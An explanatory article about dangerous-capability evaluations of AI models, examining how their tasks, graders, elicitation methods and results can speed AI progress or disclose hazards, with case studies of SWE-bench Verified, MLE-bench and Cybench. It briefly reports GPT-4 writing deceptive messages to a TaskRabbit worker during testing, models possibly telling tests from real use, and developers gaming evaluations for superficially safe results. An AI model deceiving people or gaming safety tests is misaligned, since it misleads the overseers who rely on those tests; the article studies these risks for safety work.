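# Capability spillover and hazard disclosure from dangerous-capability evaluations

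## What dangerous-capability evaluations produce, and why they are said to be worth doing in any case

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that runs with little human input. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model. Outside groups run them too, including METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents and publishes its measurements. The results help developers decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and how closely to guard it.

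Dangerous-capability evaluations have two harmful side effects. Capability spillover is progress in AI capability that results from safety work. Hazard disclosure occurs when an evaluation's tasks, methods or results reveal information that helps someone do harm. Proponents claim that the evaluations nonetheless have robust positive value, meaning that they do more good than harm whether it proves easy or hard to align AI systems, that is, to make them reliably act as people intend.

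Dangerous-capability evaluations measure a model's potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. The definition excludes realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to put its abilities to harmful use.

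### From threat model to report

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could talk an untrained person through delicate laboratory work.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to start with the decision that the result will inform. For our imaginary developer, that decision is whether to release the model without extra safeguards. The evaluators then develop a threat model, a general account of who might cause harm and how, and narrow it to a specific scenario, in this case one person with school biology, a rented room and six months. Next they look for the critical capability, the one whose absence stops such a person today. The developer asks some microbiologists, who say that beginners can follow a written procedure well enough but get stuck when a culture dies and they can't work out why.

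Nobody can responsibly test the dangerous activity itself, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safer task chosen because success on it indicates ability at the dangerous one. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the same method, which is to name an unacceptable outcome, identify a strategy that leads to it, and design a proxy task that indicates whether the AI system could carry out the strategy. The developer in the example commissions 60 problems about failed batches of baker's yeast. Each gives some lab notes and asks what went wrong and what to do next, which would be useful for a bakery to know.

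Written problems are only one format. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists four: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that a person scores, tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and human uplift trials. Uplift is how much better a person does with an AI system than without it, so a yeast uplift trial would have novices work in a real lab and give only some of them the model. Such a trial resembles the feared misuse more closely than written problems do, but it costs much more.

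A task needs a grader, which is the program, rubric or person that scores an attempt. For example, two microbiologists write a rubric that gives one point for identifying the right cause and one for proposing a remedy that would work. A second AI model applies the rubric, and a microbiologist checks a sample of its scores.

The developer must also say what score would count as dangerous. Trained technicians get 70% of the points and novices with a search engine get 25%, so it sets the threshold at 60%. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute over it does far more damage once the model has been scored. Shah and colleagues describe a buffer that gives the developer time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. The yeast evaluation provides this buffer with an alarm at 50%.

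When the model is asked the questions plainly, it scores 34%. The developer learns little from that score, since a determined user would try harder. The evaluators therefore turn to elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, agent software or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) to bring out the most a model can do. They write better prompts and build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it search papers, plan and check its own drafts. They also fine-tune a copy on worked laboratory problems, which has the added effect of stopping it from refusing to answer. With these changes, the score rises to 55%.

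Elicitation does produce gains in practice. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models, reported a further improvement of roughly 30% within a few weeks of starting such work. How far evaluators should go is less clear. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) ties the effort to the adversary's sophistication. An unsophisticated adversary calls for limited elicitation, while the most demanding standard would have evaluators continue until they know of no approach that would predictably yield a large gain. Shah and colleagues point out that some way of improving the score will always remain, and leave the right amount of effort as an open question.

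The yeast result of 55% is above the alarm and below the threshold, so the developer releases the model, starts work on safeguards for its successor and writes a report. A high score would have been easy to defend, because a model that completes the task has shown that it can. *Safety Cases* explains that a low score is harder to defend because the system might not reveal what it can do, or somebody might later modify it. Readers therefore have reason to believe a reassuring result only if the report explains how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's capabilities, but a full explanation of their methods would also show others how to get more out of the model.

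### What remains when the test is over

The yeast evaluation produces six kinds of artefact. The table shows who might want each kind if the evaluation were about something more dangerous.

| Artefact | Use in safety work | Use to a developer seeking progress | Use to a person who intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Testing later models; checking the evaluators' work | Training data, or a target to improve against | A guide to read, or data for fine-tuning an open model |
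| Graders | Scoring later models the same way | A reward signal for training | A check on their own attempts |
| Elicitation methods | Keeping other evaluators from underestimating a model | Better products and agents | More help from a model they already have |
| Transcripts | Finding out why a model failed | A record of weaknesses to fix | Any correct dangerous step that the model wrote down |
| Specially trained models | Estimating what a capable adversary could reach | A worked example of how to raise an ability | Direct assistance, if the model leaks |
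| Results | Decisions by managers, regulators and the public | News of what is possible and where rivals stand | News of which tasks an AI system can help with |

Developers have reason to train models specially for these evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of using the best scaffolds available to test a version of its model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which "may require a separate model variant". The policy still treats the resulting score as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

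Some of these artefacts also leave the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. They describe three levels of access. These range from black-box use, in which an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs and gets minimal information about it, to white-box access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. Greater access should produce better evaluations, but it also exposes more sensitive material to more people, so rigour and secrecy conflict even before anything is published.

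### The claim that measurement pays in every scenario

The clearest scenario-based argument for accepting these risks comes from *Core views on AI safety* (2023) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company does not assume it knows how hard AI safety will turn out to be, and describes three possibilities. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can avert it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

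Anthropic then says it wants to develop better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe they are. The latter are useful in every scenario. If safety is easy to achieve, they demonstrate that the systems are safe. In the intermediate case, Anthropic considers them essential for ensuring that the risk is low. If safety is unattainable, they provide the evidence to convince everyone else.

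This supports dangerous-capability evaluation only in part. "Identifying how safe or unsafe" a system is also involves work such as interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and tests for deception. Capability tests do have a clear role in the optimistic scenario, where Anthropic still counts intentional misuse among the main risks. In the same document, Anthropic concedes that drawing out dangerous capacities "carries obvious risks" in larger models. It was discussing experiments that deliberately train harmful traits into small models, and it said it did not plan to do that research on models capable of serious harm. Evaluators of a leading model can't make the same promise, because they are trying to find out whether the model is capable of serious harm.

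Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center housed the evaluation team that later became METR, bases his argument on disagreement between people. Speaking only for himself in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he holds that sharing such information significantly reduces risk, even though it may bring more investment into the field. He means most of what the table above lists: tasks and evaluation frameworks, results, accounts of what AI agents do well and badly, and details of agent design that evaluators can't easily separate from the results.

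He gives three practical reasons. Developers who underestimate their systems will spend too little on precautions such as security. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes, for example, that its model cannot tell a test from real use.

Christiano calls the importance of this information "pretty robust across worldviews". He cites his own picture of the risk, the general presumption among scientists that more accurate information tends to reduce risk, and the views of the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. That circle's background views differ greatly from his, but its accounts of how AI goes wrong tend to involve wild underestimates of what a model can do. Christiano admits, though, that Yudkowsky would probably still oppose sharing the information. This is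 a large admission, because someone can agree that ignorance of capabilities is dangerous and still think that publishing them makes matters worse. The support across worldviews is therefore only for the claim that somebody ought to know what models can do. Whether everybody should know depends on the balance of benefit and harm, and there Christiano relies on his own rough guess that the benefits are several times greater than the harm from faster progress.

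Other organisations argue for measurement without claiming that the argument holds in every scenario. METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, a call for grant proposals from the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, points to if-then commitments, in which a company agrees in advance to act, perhaps by pausing training, if its system shows certain abilities. These commitments only work if someone can measure those abilities. However, *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 forum post by a contributor to METR's task suite, argues that measuring general capabilities probably raises the overall risk from AI.

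### The hazards, and two costs that come apart

Shevlane and colleagues recommended these evaluations but also listed ways they could do harm. The first is that the field might spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development through four kinds of information.

Evaluation results can show that a new offensive technology works and so attract money to it. The paper borrows a comparison with the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was supposedly that one was possible. Evaluation datasets are dual-use because other people can fine-tune models on them. Elicitation techniques could help a bad actor with access to a similar model, and the paper urges particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

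For trained models, it distinguishes between following an off-the-shelf method and making a dangerous model in a way that would itself count as a research contribution. It compares the latter to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study them, and suggests that such work may need very high security.

Competitive pressure is another hazard. Scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a company that sees a rival's results before release may learn that it is behind and cut safety work to catch up. The paper suggests that developers could tell each other about alignment problems promptly, about dangerous capabilities only when a model passes some high threshold, and about all other results at deployment.

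Another problem is superficial safety. If developers train on an evaluation, by accident or to get past an auditor, a good result is no longer evidence that the model is safe. The authors mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest keeping some tests private. They also describe a slower version, in which nobody trains on the tests but developers keep discarding models that fail them, and over the years the field selects for training methods that produce models that only look safe.

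Finally, a test can do damage while it runs. During an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model wrote deceptive messages that testers sent to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. In an extreme case, a model being tested for the ability to copy itself across the internet could actually do so if the test were badly managed.

Harm during testing is an accident, and superficial safety spoils the measurement, so both differ in kind from spillover and disclosure. Spillover and disclosure are the two risks at issue in the robust-value claim, and both fall under the first hazard, where the paper mentions proliferation and acceleration together. They are worth separating because faster progress for everyone and help for people who intend harm don't always occur together.

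The scaffold from the yeast evaluation is software that helps a model plan, search and check its drafts, so it would improve the model's work on tax returns as readily as on microbiology. Publishing it could speed up the development of AI products everywhere without giving a would-be attacker any information about how to hurt people. Similarly, developers could immediately train models on a set of automatically graded machine-learning engineering tasks, though the set contains no instructions for making a weapon.

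A transcript can help someone cause harm while doing little to help a developer improve a model. Suppose a model correctly explains the step that defeats most beginners in a dangerous procedure. Someone who wants to carry out the procedure needs only that page. A developer gains almost nothing from a single solved problem, especially one the model can already solve.

The difference matters most when evaluators decide whom to share their materials with. If an evaluator sends a full set of tasks and answers to five leading developers under a confidentiality agreement, this keeps it from nearly everyone who might use it as a manual but gives it to the five organisations best placed to train on it.

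## Evaluation tasks as targets and training environments for developers

A developer that obtains a set of evaluation tasks and a working grader can run its system on the tasks after every change and keep the changes that raise the score, or it can train a model on the tasks directly. In both cases, the evaluators have already done the hard work of writing the tasks and building a grader that can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

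### How a score becomes a target, and then a reward

Suppose the developer in the yeast example publishes its 60 problems, its rubric and the AI model that applies the rubric. A small company that sells a laboratory assistant downloads them and finds that its product scores 30%. An engineer lets the assistant search old laboratory notes before it answers. The score rises to 38%, so she keeps the change. She adds a second model to check the answers, sees no difference and removes it. Two weeks and 40 changes later, the assistant scores 52%, and she posts the result on a public ranking with a description of her method. A rival copies the method and adds to it. Both products are now better at explaining why a culture died, although neither company trained a model or thought about weapons.

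Researchers do the same sifting in public, usually through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see how the score changes. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ablations of an agent that builds machine-learning models. The full system did well enough to earn a medal on 81.82% of 22 tasks. That figure fell to 68.18% without its method for sharing ideas between separate lines of attempts, and fell by the same amount without its memory of earlier attempts. These results help other developers see which parts are worth copying, although the evidence is limited because each drop amounts to only three medals.

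In the second route, developers use the grader's score as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. A reinforcement-learning environment is a task with a grader whose score serves as that reward, so an evaluation with an automatic grader already has most of what a training environment needs.

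Group relative policy optimization, a common training algorithm, shows how little else is necessary. In the version that Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AceGRPO*, the model makes several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts at a yeast problem score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the two failures an advantage of about −1 and the two successes about +1. If all four attempts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

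Trainers want tasks that a model solves some of the time. Evaluators do too, because a test that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't show which model is more capable. Tasks of the right difficulty for evaluating today's best models are therefore also good for training them.

A cheaper method uses no reward during training. Researchers let a model attempt many tasks, use the grader to filter out the failures, and fine-tune the model on the successful attempts.

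Neither method requires the evaluators' own tasks. A developer can write or collect new tasks in the same format, train on those, and use the original set to check whether the training worked. Contract terms that forbid training on a particular set of tasks do not prevent this. A benchmark (a shared set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring) can therefore contribute to progress as a way to measure it, even when no model has trained on it.

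### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, is a set of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets the project's code and a user's report of a problem, and must edit the code to fix it. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests failed before the project's own fix and should pass after the model's edit. The rest already passed, and they check whether the edit broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

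OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks catastrophic risks from its models. The ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's "medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI worried that the benchmark understated models' abilities. For its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of these tasks for overly vague problem reports, tests that might reject a correct fix, or other faults. In August 2024 it released a cleaned set of 500 tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

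The model was the same in both cases. OpenAI had fixed a benchmark that underestimated a risk, as a safety team should. The fix was just as useful to anyone building a coding agent, because a test that marks correct work as wrong misleads engineers and provides a poor reward for training. OpenAI also published the reviewers' annotations, which let users sort the tasks by difficulty, and helped develop new software that made the benchmark easier to run.

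OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark a standard metric in releases of leading models. The best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution with a different function name would crash the test. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other 5.1% had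 miscellaneous flaws.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%, only three points above the record. To score much higher, it would have to guess or already know what the hidden tests required.

Some models already knew details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it drew on the project's later release notes to supply a parameter that the problem statement had not explicitly required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that further gains in the score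 increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

This is evidence of contamination, which can happen without anyone deliberately training on the benchmark. The problems come from public code that many developers use as training data, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably seen it. Contamination also complicates the case for capability spillover, because remembered answers raise a model's score without making it better at fixing new faults. The last few points on SWE-bench Verified are therefore weak evidence for or against real progress.

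An older result is more informative because it holds the model fixed. When OpenAI released the cleaned set, it noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. Many teams had tried different software around the same model, and a public ranking had shown which versions worked. This is an example of the first route, but it happened on the academic benchmark, before OpenAI's version existed.

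The format also spread into training. Cai and colleagues cite SWE-RL and DeepSWE among several projects that train coding agents by reinforcement learning, using feedback from running the code. Safety teams and product teams had settled on the same kind of task, though none of this work depended on a safety team.

### MLE-bench and the agents built for it

Many safety researchers worry most about AI's ability to carry out AI research, for which software engineering is a rough stand-in. In October 2024, OpenAI produced a closer one, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024), which uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. An agent receives the contest description and data, has 24 hours to train models on its own, and submits its predictions. The grader compares its score with those of the original human entrants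 and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% in a contest with fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10% in one with more than 1,000. The main measure is the share of attempts that earn any medal. For comparison, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

In the paper's ethics statement, Chan and colleagues warn that agents that can improve their own training code could advance leading models much faster than human researchers do, and might do so before anyone has learned to secure or align the results. They released the benchmark partly to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs" and suggested it as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also noted that SWE-bench scores were climbing quickly and predicted that scores on their own benchmark might do the same.

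The best agent in the paper combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle contests, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Other groups soon built agents to beat it. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu that keeps several populations of candidate programs, selects the better ones and recombines them. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents ML-Master 2.0, which condenses its experimental logs into notes it can reuse on later problems. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, saves complete working states so an agent can abandon a dead end and resume from an earlier point. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIST, in which parallel workers try deliberately different ideas and pass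 on what the results support.

| System | Date | Conditions | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | October 2024 | o1-preview, 24 hours, average of 16 runs | 16.9% |
| FM Agent | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours, average of 3 runs | 43.56% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | January 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 24 hours, average of 3 runs | 56.44% |
| MLEvolve | June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 hours, average of 3 runs | 65.3% |
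| ScienceFlow | August 2026 | 24 hours | 70.22% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | Tally of 55 medals in 75 contests | 73.3% |
| PRAXIST | August 2026 | Tally of 60 medals in 75 contests | 80.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The last two figures, both from PRAXIST's developers, are counts of medals, while most of the others are averages over repeated runs. The number of attempts also makes a large difference. In the original paper, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight tries at each contest. MLEvolve ran on an Nvidia H200, which is far more powerful than the A10 that OpenAI used in 2024, but it had half the time. The contests and many winning solutions are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated GPT-4o's scores, but they offered no such assurance about later models. When they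 rewrote the descriptions to disguise the contests, GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% before.

Even so, a climb from 17% to somewhere above 65% in under two years is too large to attribute to conditions. It comes partly from better underlying models and partly from better agents. Du and colleagues collected results that help separate the two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 hours, two different agent frameworks scored 43.6% and 44.0%. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, three frameworks scored 50.7%, 56.0% and 62.7%. The choice of framework changed the score by as much as 12 points on the same model, but even the lowest score on the new model was higher than both scores on the old one.

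Claude Code's score of 73.3% supports the same conclusion. Claude Code is a general coding product from Anthropic, yet it scored higher than every specialised agent in the table except PRAXIST. If that result holds in a like-for-like comparison, a model that Anthropic was going to build anyway could match much of what two years of work on Kaggle agents achieved.

Other results suggest that the specialised work has wider uses. Du and colleagues applied MLEvolve to 15 open-ended mathematical problems and got the best result on 11 of them, ahead of systems designed for that purpose. FM Agent also writes kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on graphics chips. On a set of difficult examples, its kernels ran between 2 and 20 times as fast as those from a standard automatic optimiser. Faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to train and run, so this is progress in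 AI capability. However, Baidu measured the speedup on a separate benchmark, and nothing shows that MLE-bench was necessary to achieve it.

Zhu and colleagues explicitly place their agent within "AI-for-AI", in which "AI systems autonomously drive the advancement of AI itself", and treat the tasks in MLE-bench as the defining challenge for it. OpenAI published the benchmark so that people could anticipate this ability, and within 15 months another group was using it as a test bed for developing the ability.

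### Training on similar contests

The agents in the table mostly leave the underlying model unchanged, but Cai and colleagues used contests of this kind as a training environment. They started from MLE-Dojo, a public collection of machine-learning contests for agents to practise on, and removed 68 tasks that overlapped with MLE-bench, leaving 134 for training.

Their reward comes from the leaderboard. If a submission would have ranked $p$th among $N$ human entrants, its score is $s = 1 - p/N$, so 50th place out of 1,000 gives 0.95. When the model is refining an earlier solution with score $s_p$, the reward also depends on how much of the remaining gap it has closed:

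$$R = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \max\left(0, \frac{s - s_p}{1 - s_p + \epsilon}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts, and an invalid submission receives no reward. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap, so with equal weights the reward would be about 0.70. The second part encourages further improvement once the model has a decent solution.

A training run can take hours to produce one such reward, so the team had to avoid wasting attempts. It turned every intermediate result, including crashed programs, into a new starting point for practice. It applied the earlier point about difficulty by sampling more often from starting points where the model's attempts had mixed results and room to improve.

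The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest contests, its medal rate rose from 27.27% to 51.52%, and it reached a first valid submission in about 4 steps instead of 18. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the team's two refinements reached a medal rate of 34.85%. The margins of error are wide because there were only 22 contests, repeated three times, but the improvement amounts to about five extra medals.

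The model practised on other contests and was tested on MLE-bench, so its gain can't come from recalling benchmark answers seen during this training. That makes the finding more worrying for spillover, because the model became better at a type of work. It still scored below the leading commercial models that Cai and colleagues tested, which scored between 56% and 61%. The training brought a small, open model closer to a level that others had already reached, so the result is better evidence of how an ability spreads than of how soon it first appears.

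The 68 discarded tasks made up a third of the original training collection. A team that did not check for overlap would have trained on much of the test without knowing it.

### Security agents and Cybench

Capture-the-flag security contests are unusually simple to grade. The organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or file. A contestant solves the challenge by submitting the right string, which a computer can check instantly. Evaluators use these contests to measure how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. Cybench, one of the harder collections, has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions.

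Until 2025, the existing collections were only for testing. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one for training, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. The team, mostly at Amazon's cloud-computing division, took 658 challenges from a teaching archive that Arizona State University maintains and used a language model to package each one to run on any machine. Packaging one challenge could take an expert an hour. The automated process took half a second on average, and 98% of the packages passed the team's checks in three separate rounds.

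Two existing models then attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from people's published solutions. Zhuo and colleagues kept only successful attempts, at most two per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on the remaining 486 attempts. Scores on Cybench and two other test sets rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over strong baselines. The largest model solved 31.9% of challenges on the first try, about the same as considerably larger or commercial models of the time.

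Cyber-Zero, an earlier project with the same lead author, fine-tuned open models without running the challenges, using thousands of attempts that other language models had made up. Zhuo and colleagues credit that approach with closing the gap between open and commercial models on such tasks, but they note its cost and the difficulty of knowing whether an invented attempt would work.

Both projects used Cybench to measure performance. For CTF-Dojo, the team removed three training challenges that also appeared in the test sets. Very little of the training material therefore came from dangerous-capability evaluation. Teachers and contest organisers had produced the challenges for people between 2011 and 2025. The test sets provided a common way to show that the method worked and a list of stronger models to catch up with.

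### What would have happened without the benchmarks

Developers clearly optimised against these tests, but it doesn't follow that capabilities arrived sooner as a result. Measuring this counterfactual acceleration would require knowing when the capabilities would have arrived without the evaluation work, which nobody has observed.

If OpenAI had kept SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench private, developers of coding agents would still have had the original SWE-bench, and developers of data-science agents would probably have used another benchmark. A week before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, agents had already reached 20% on the full SWE-bench and 43% on its easier subset. AIDE's makers announced their Kaggle agent in April 2024, six months before MLE-bench appeared. The MLE-bench paper lists an earlier benchmark that also drew on Kaggle and another that a different group was preparing at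 the same time. The contests in MLE-bench had offered human entrants nearly $2 million in prizes, so there were public scores and a reason to raise them long before any safety team became involved.

The opposing view is that publishing an evaluation helps developers improve their agents, whatever the publisher's reasons. Developers have plenty of ideas for improving an agent but few trustworthy ways to tell which ones work. Systems like FM Agent depend completely on an automatic evaluator, because they generate large numbers of candidate programs and keep the ones it scores highest. Building a good evaluator takes considerable effort. OpenAI's team screened 586 contests by hand to find its 75, and at least two machine-learning engineers examined each contest in the final set. Publishing the result gives every developer months of skilled work for free. The forum post *Measuring is not enough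 anymore* takes this view.

The usual reply, which has considerable merit, is that leading laboratories have their own internal tests. A company that trains models needs to know which training runs are succeeding, and it has its own code, its own users and the money to hire experts. It can also buy reinforcement-learning environments from specialist firms. When SWE-bench Verified failed, OpenAI switched to another public test for its announcements and said it would keep investing in privately written tests, for which experts set the tasks and grade the answers. A public benchmark is unlikely to determine whether such a company's model learns to write software.

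The reply is much weaker for everyone else. The agents that climbed the MLE-bench leaderboard came from Baidu, Huawei, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Sapient Intelligence. Some of these could afford to build a private benchmark of the same quality, though a university group might struggle, and none could have used one to compare its results with the others'. Readers at another company also can't learn from a private score that a method deserves copying. The leading laboratories can read the resulting papers too, so methods that outsiders discovered on a public test may end up in the most advanced systems, though it is hard to establish from outside whether they have.

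How much a published benchmark adds also depends on how easily others could have made it. CTF-Dojo shows that making one takes far less work than it used to in fields where raw material is abundant and a computer can check the answers, so an evaluator who packages public security challenges saves other developers less and less work. Tasks that experts write from experience, such as a set of sixty problems by microbiologists, would give a developer more that it did not already have, because no archive contains them and nobody can generate the correct answers automatically.

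The evidence suggests that SWE-bench Verified and Cybench had small effects. SWE-bench Verified improved a target that developers were already pursuing, and Cybench helped others measure progress made with older teaching material. MLE-bench is the most likely of the three to have made a difference, because so many groups organised their work around it. But a general coding product also performed strongly on it, which suggests that the ability would have arrived at about the same time without the benchmark.

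### Why some dangerous-capability tests attract more optimisation than others

All three cases concern skills that people pay for. Companies want software that fixes faults, builds predictive models and finds security holes before an attacker does. Developers therefore have reason to advertise high scores and publish the methods that raise them. Baidu presents FM Agent both as a tool for industrial research and as a system that sets benchmark records.

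A test that applies only to malicious use offers developers no such reward. For example, a benchmark might measure how well a model could help someone evade the screening that suppliers apply to orders for dangerous biological materials. Honest customers don't want this skill, and a company that announced a record score would face questions from regulators. Its engineers would have more reason to train the model to refuse. The people with a motive to raise the score are evaluators, who want to know the worst a model can do, and criminals, who don't compete publicly. Such a test therefore carries little risk of capability spillover. Its main risk is hazard disclosure, because someone may learn harmful information from the tasks themselves.

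Security falls between the two because the ability to find a weakness helps both people who repair it and people who exploit it. Zhuo and colleagues present their work as a response to the growing number of systems that need defending. They could publish openly and gain credit for it because the defensive use is real.

Proxy tasks complicate this division because a proxy that reduces hazard disclosure can increase spillover. Harmless tasks that require real expertise tend to be useful to ordinary businesses. The yeast problems contain no information about weapons, so the developer could publish them with few misgivings, but for the same reason they would be an excellent target for the company with the laboratory assistant.

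Dangerous and ordinary skills are also hard to separate within the models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) statistically derived a single measure of general ability from dozens of language models' scores on common capability benchmarks, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks tracked it. Many tracked it closely, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. On tests of hazardous knowledge, however, more capable models tend to score as less safe, because they know more that could help with weapons.

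That finding reduces the share of blame that falls on evaluators, because ordinary progress raises hazardous ability even when developers don't use a hazard benchmark. It also makes it less plausible that developers could improve on a hazard benchmark without raising general ability too. But a correlation across models can't settle whether practice on one narrow test improves anything else. Larger models trained on more data do better at almost everything, which would produce the same pattern even if such practice didn't transfer. Cai and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that practice transfers, but only from one set of Kaggle-style contests to another.

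In automated AI research, the profitable skill is also the dangerous one, because the feared outcome is that AI development speeds up beyond anyone's ability to manage it. By contrast, if a model can help with a pathogen, its developer can try to remove that skill and keep the profitable ones. A developer that works to raise its score on a test of automated AI research is working towards the danger the test was designed to detect, and has strong commercial reasons to continue.

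## Elicitation methods that raise the performance they measure

Evaluators can speed up AI progress even if they never release a task, because part of their job is finding ways to make a model perform better. In the yeast example, elicitation raised the model's performance from 34% to 55%. The developer learned more about the risk, but it also has a better laboratory assistant and could put the scaffold into a product the same week.

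### The elicitation gap

Evaluators have to try at least as hard as a determined user would to find a model's dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that evaluators can judge the risk of misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding these abilities. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but not necessarily a state with its own specialists.

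The elicitation gap is the difference between the score with full elicitation and the score with default use:

$$G = S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{default}}$$

The gap is 21 points for the yeast model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap, of about 29 points, from a 2025 forecast of AI agents' capabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 50%, the same model would have been classified as safe or dangerous depending on the software around it.

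Nobody observes $S_{\text{full}}$ directly. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model, so a measured gap is only the largest anyone has found so far. The gap also depends on the kind of attacker the elicitation is meant to represent. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

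*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, states that a claim about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't include how the testers elicited that capability.

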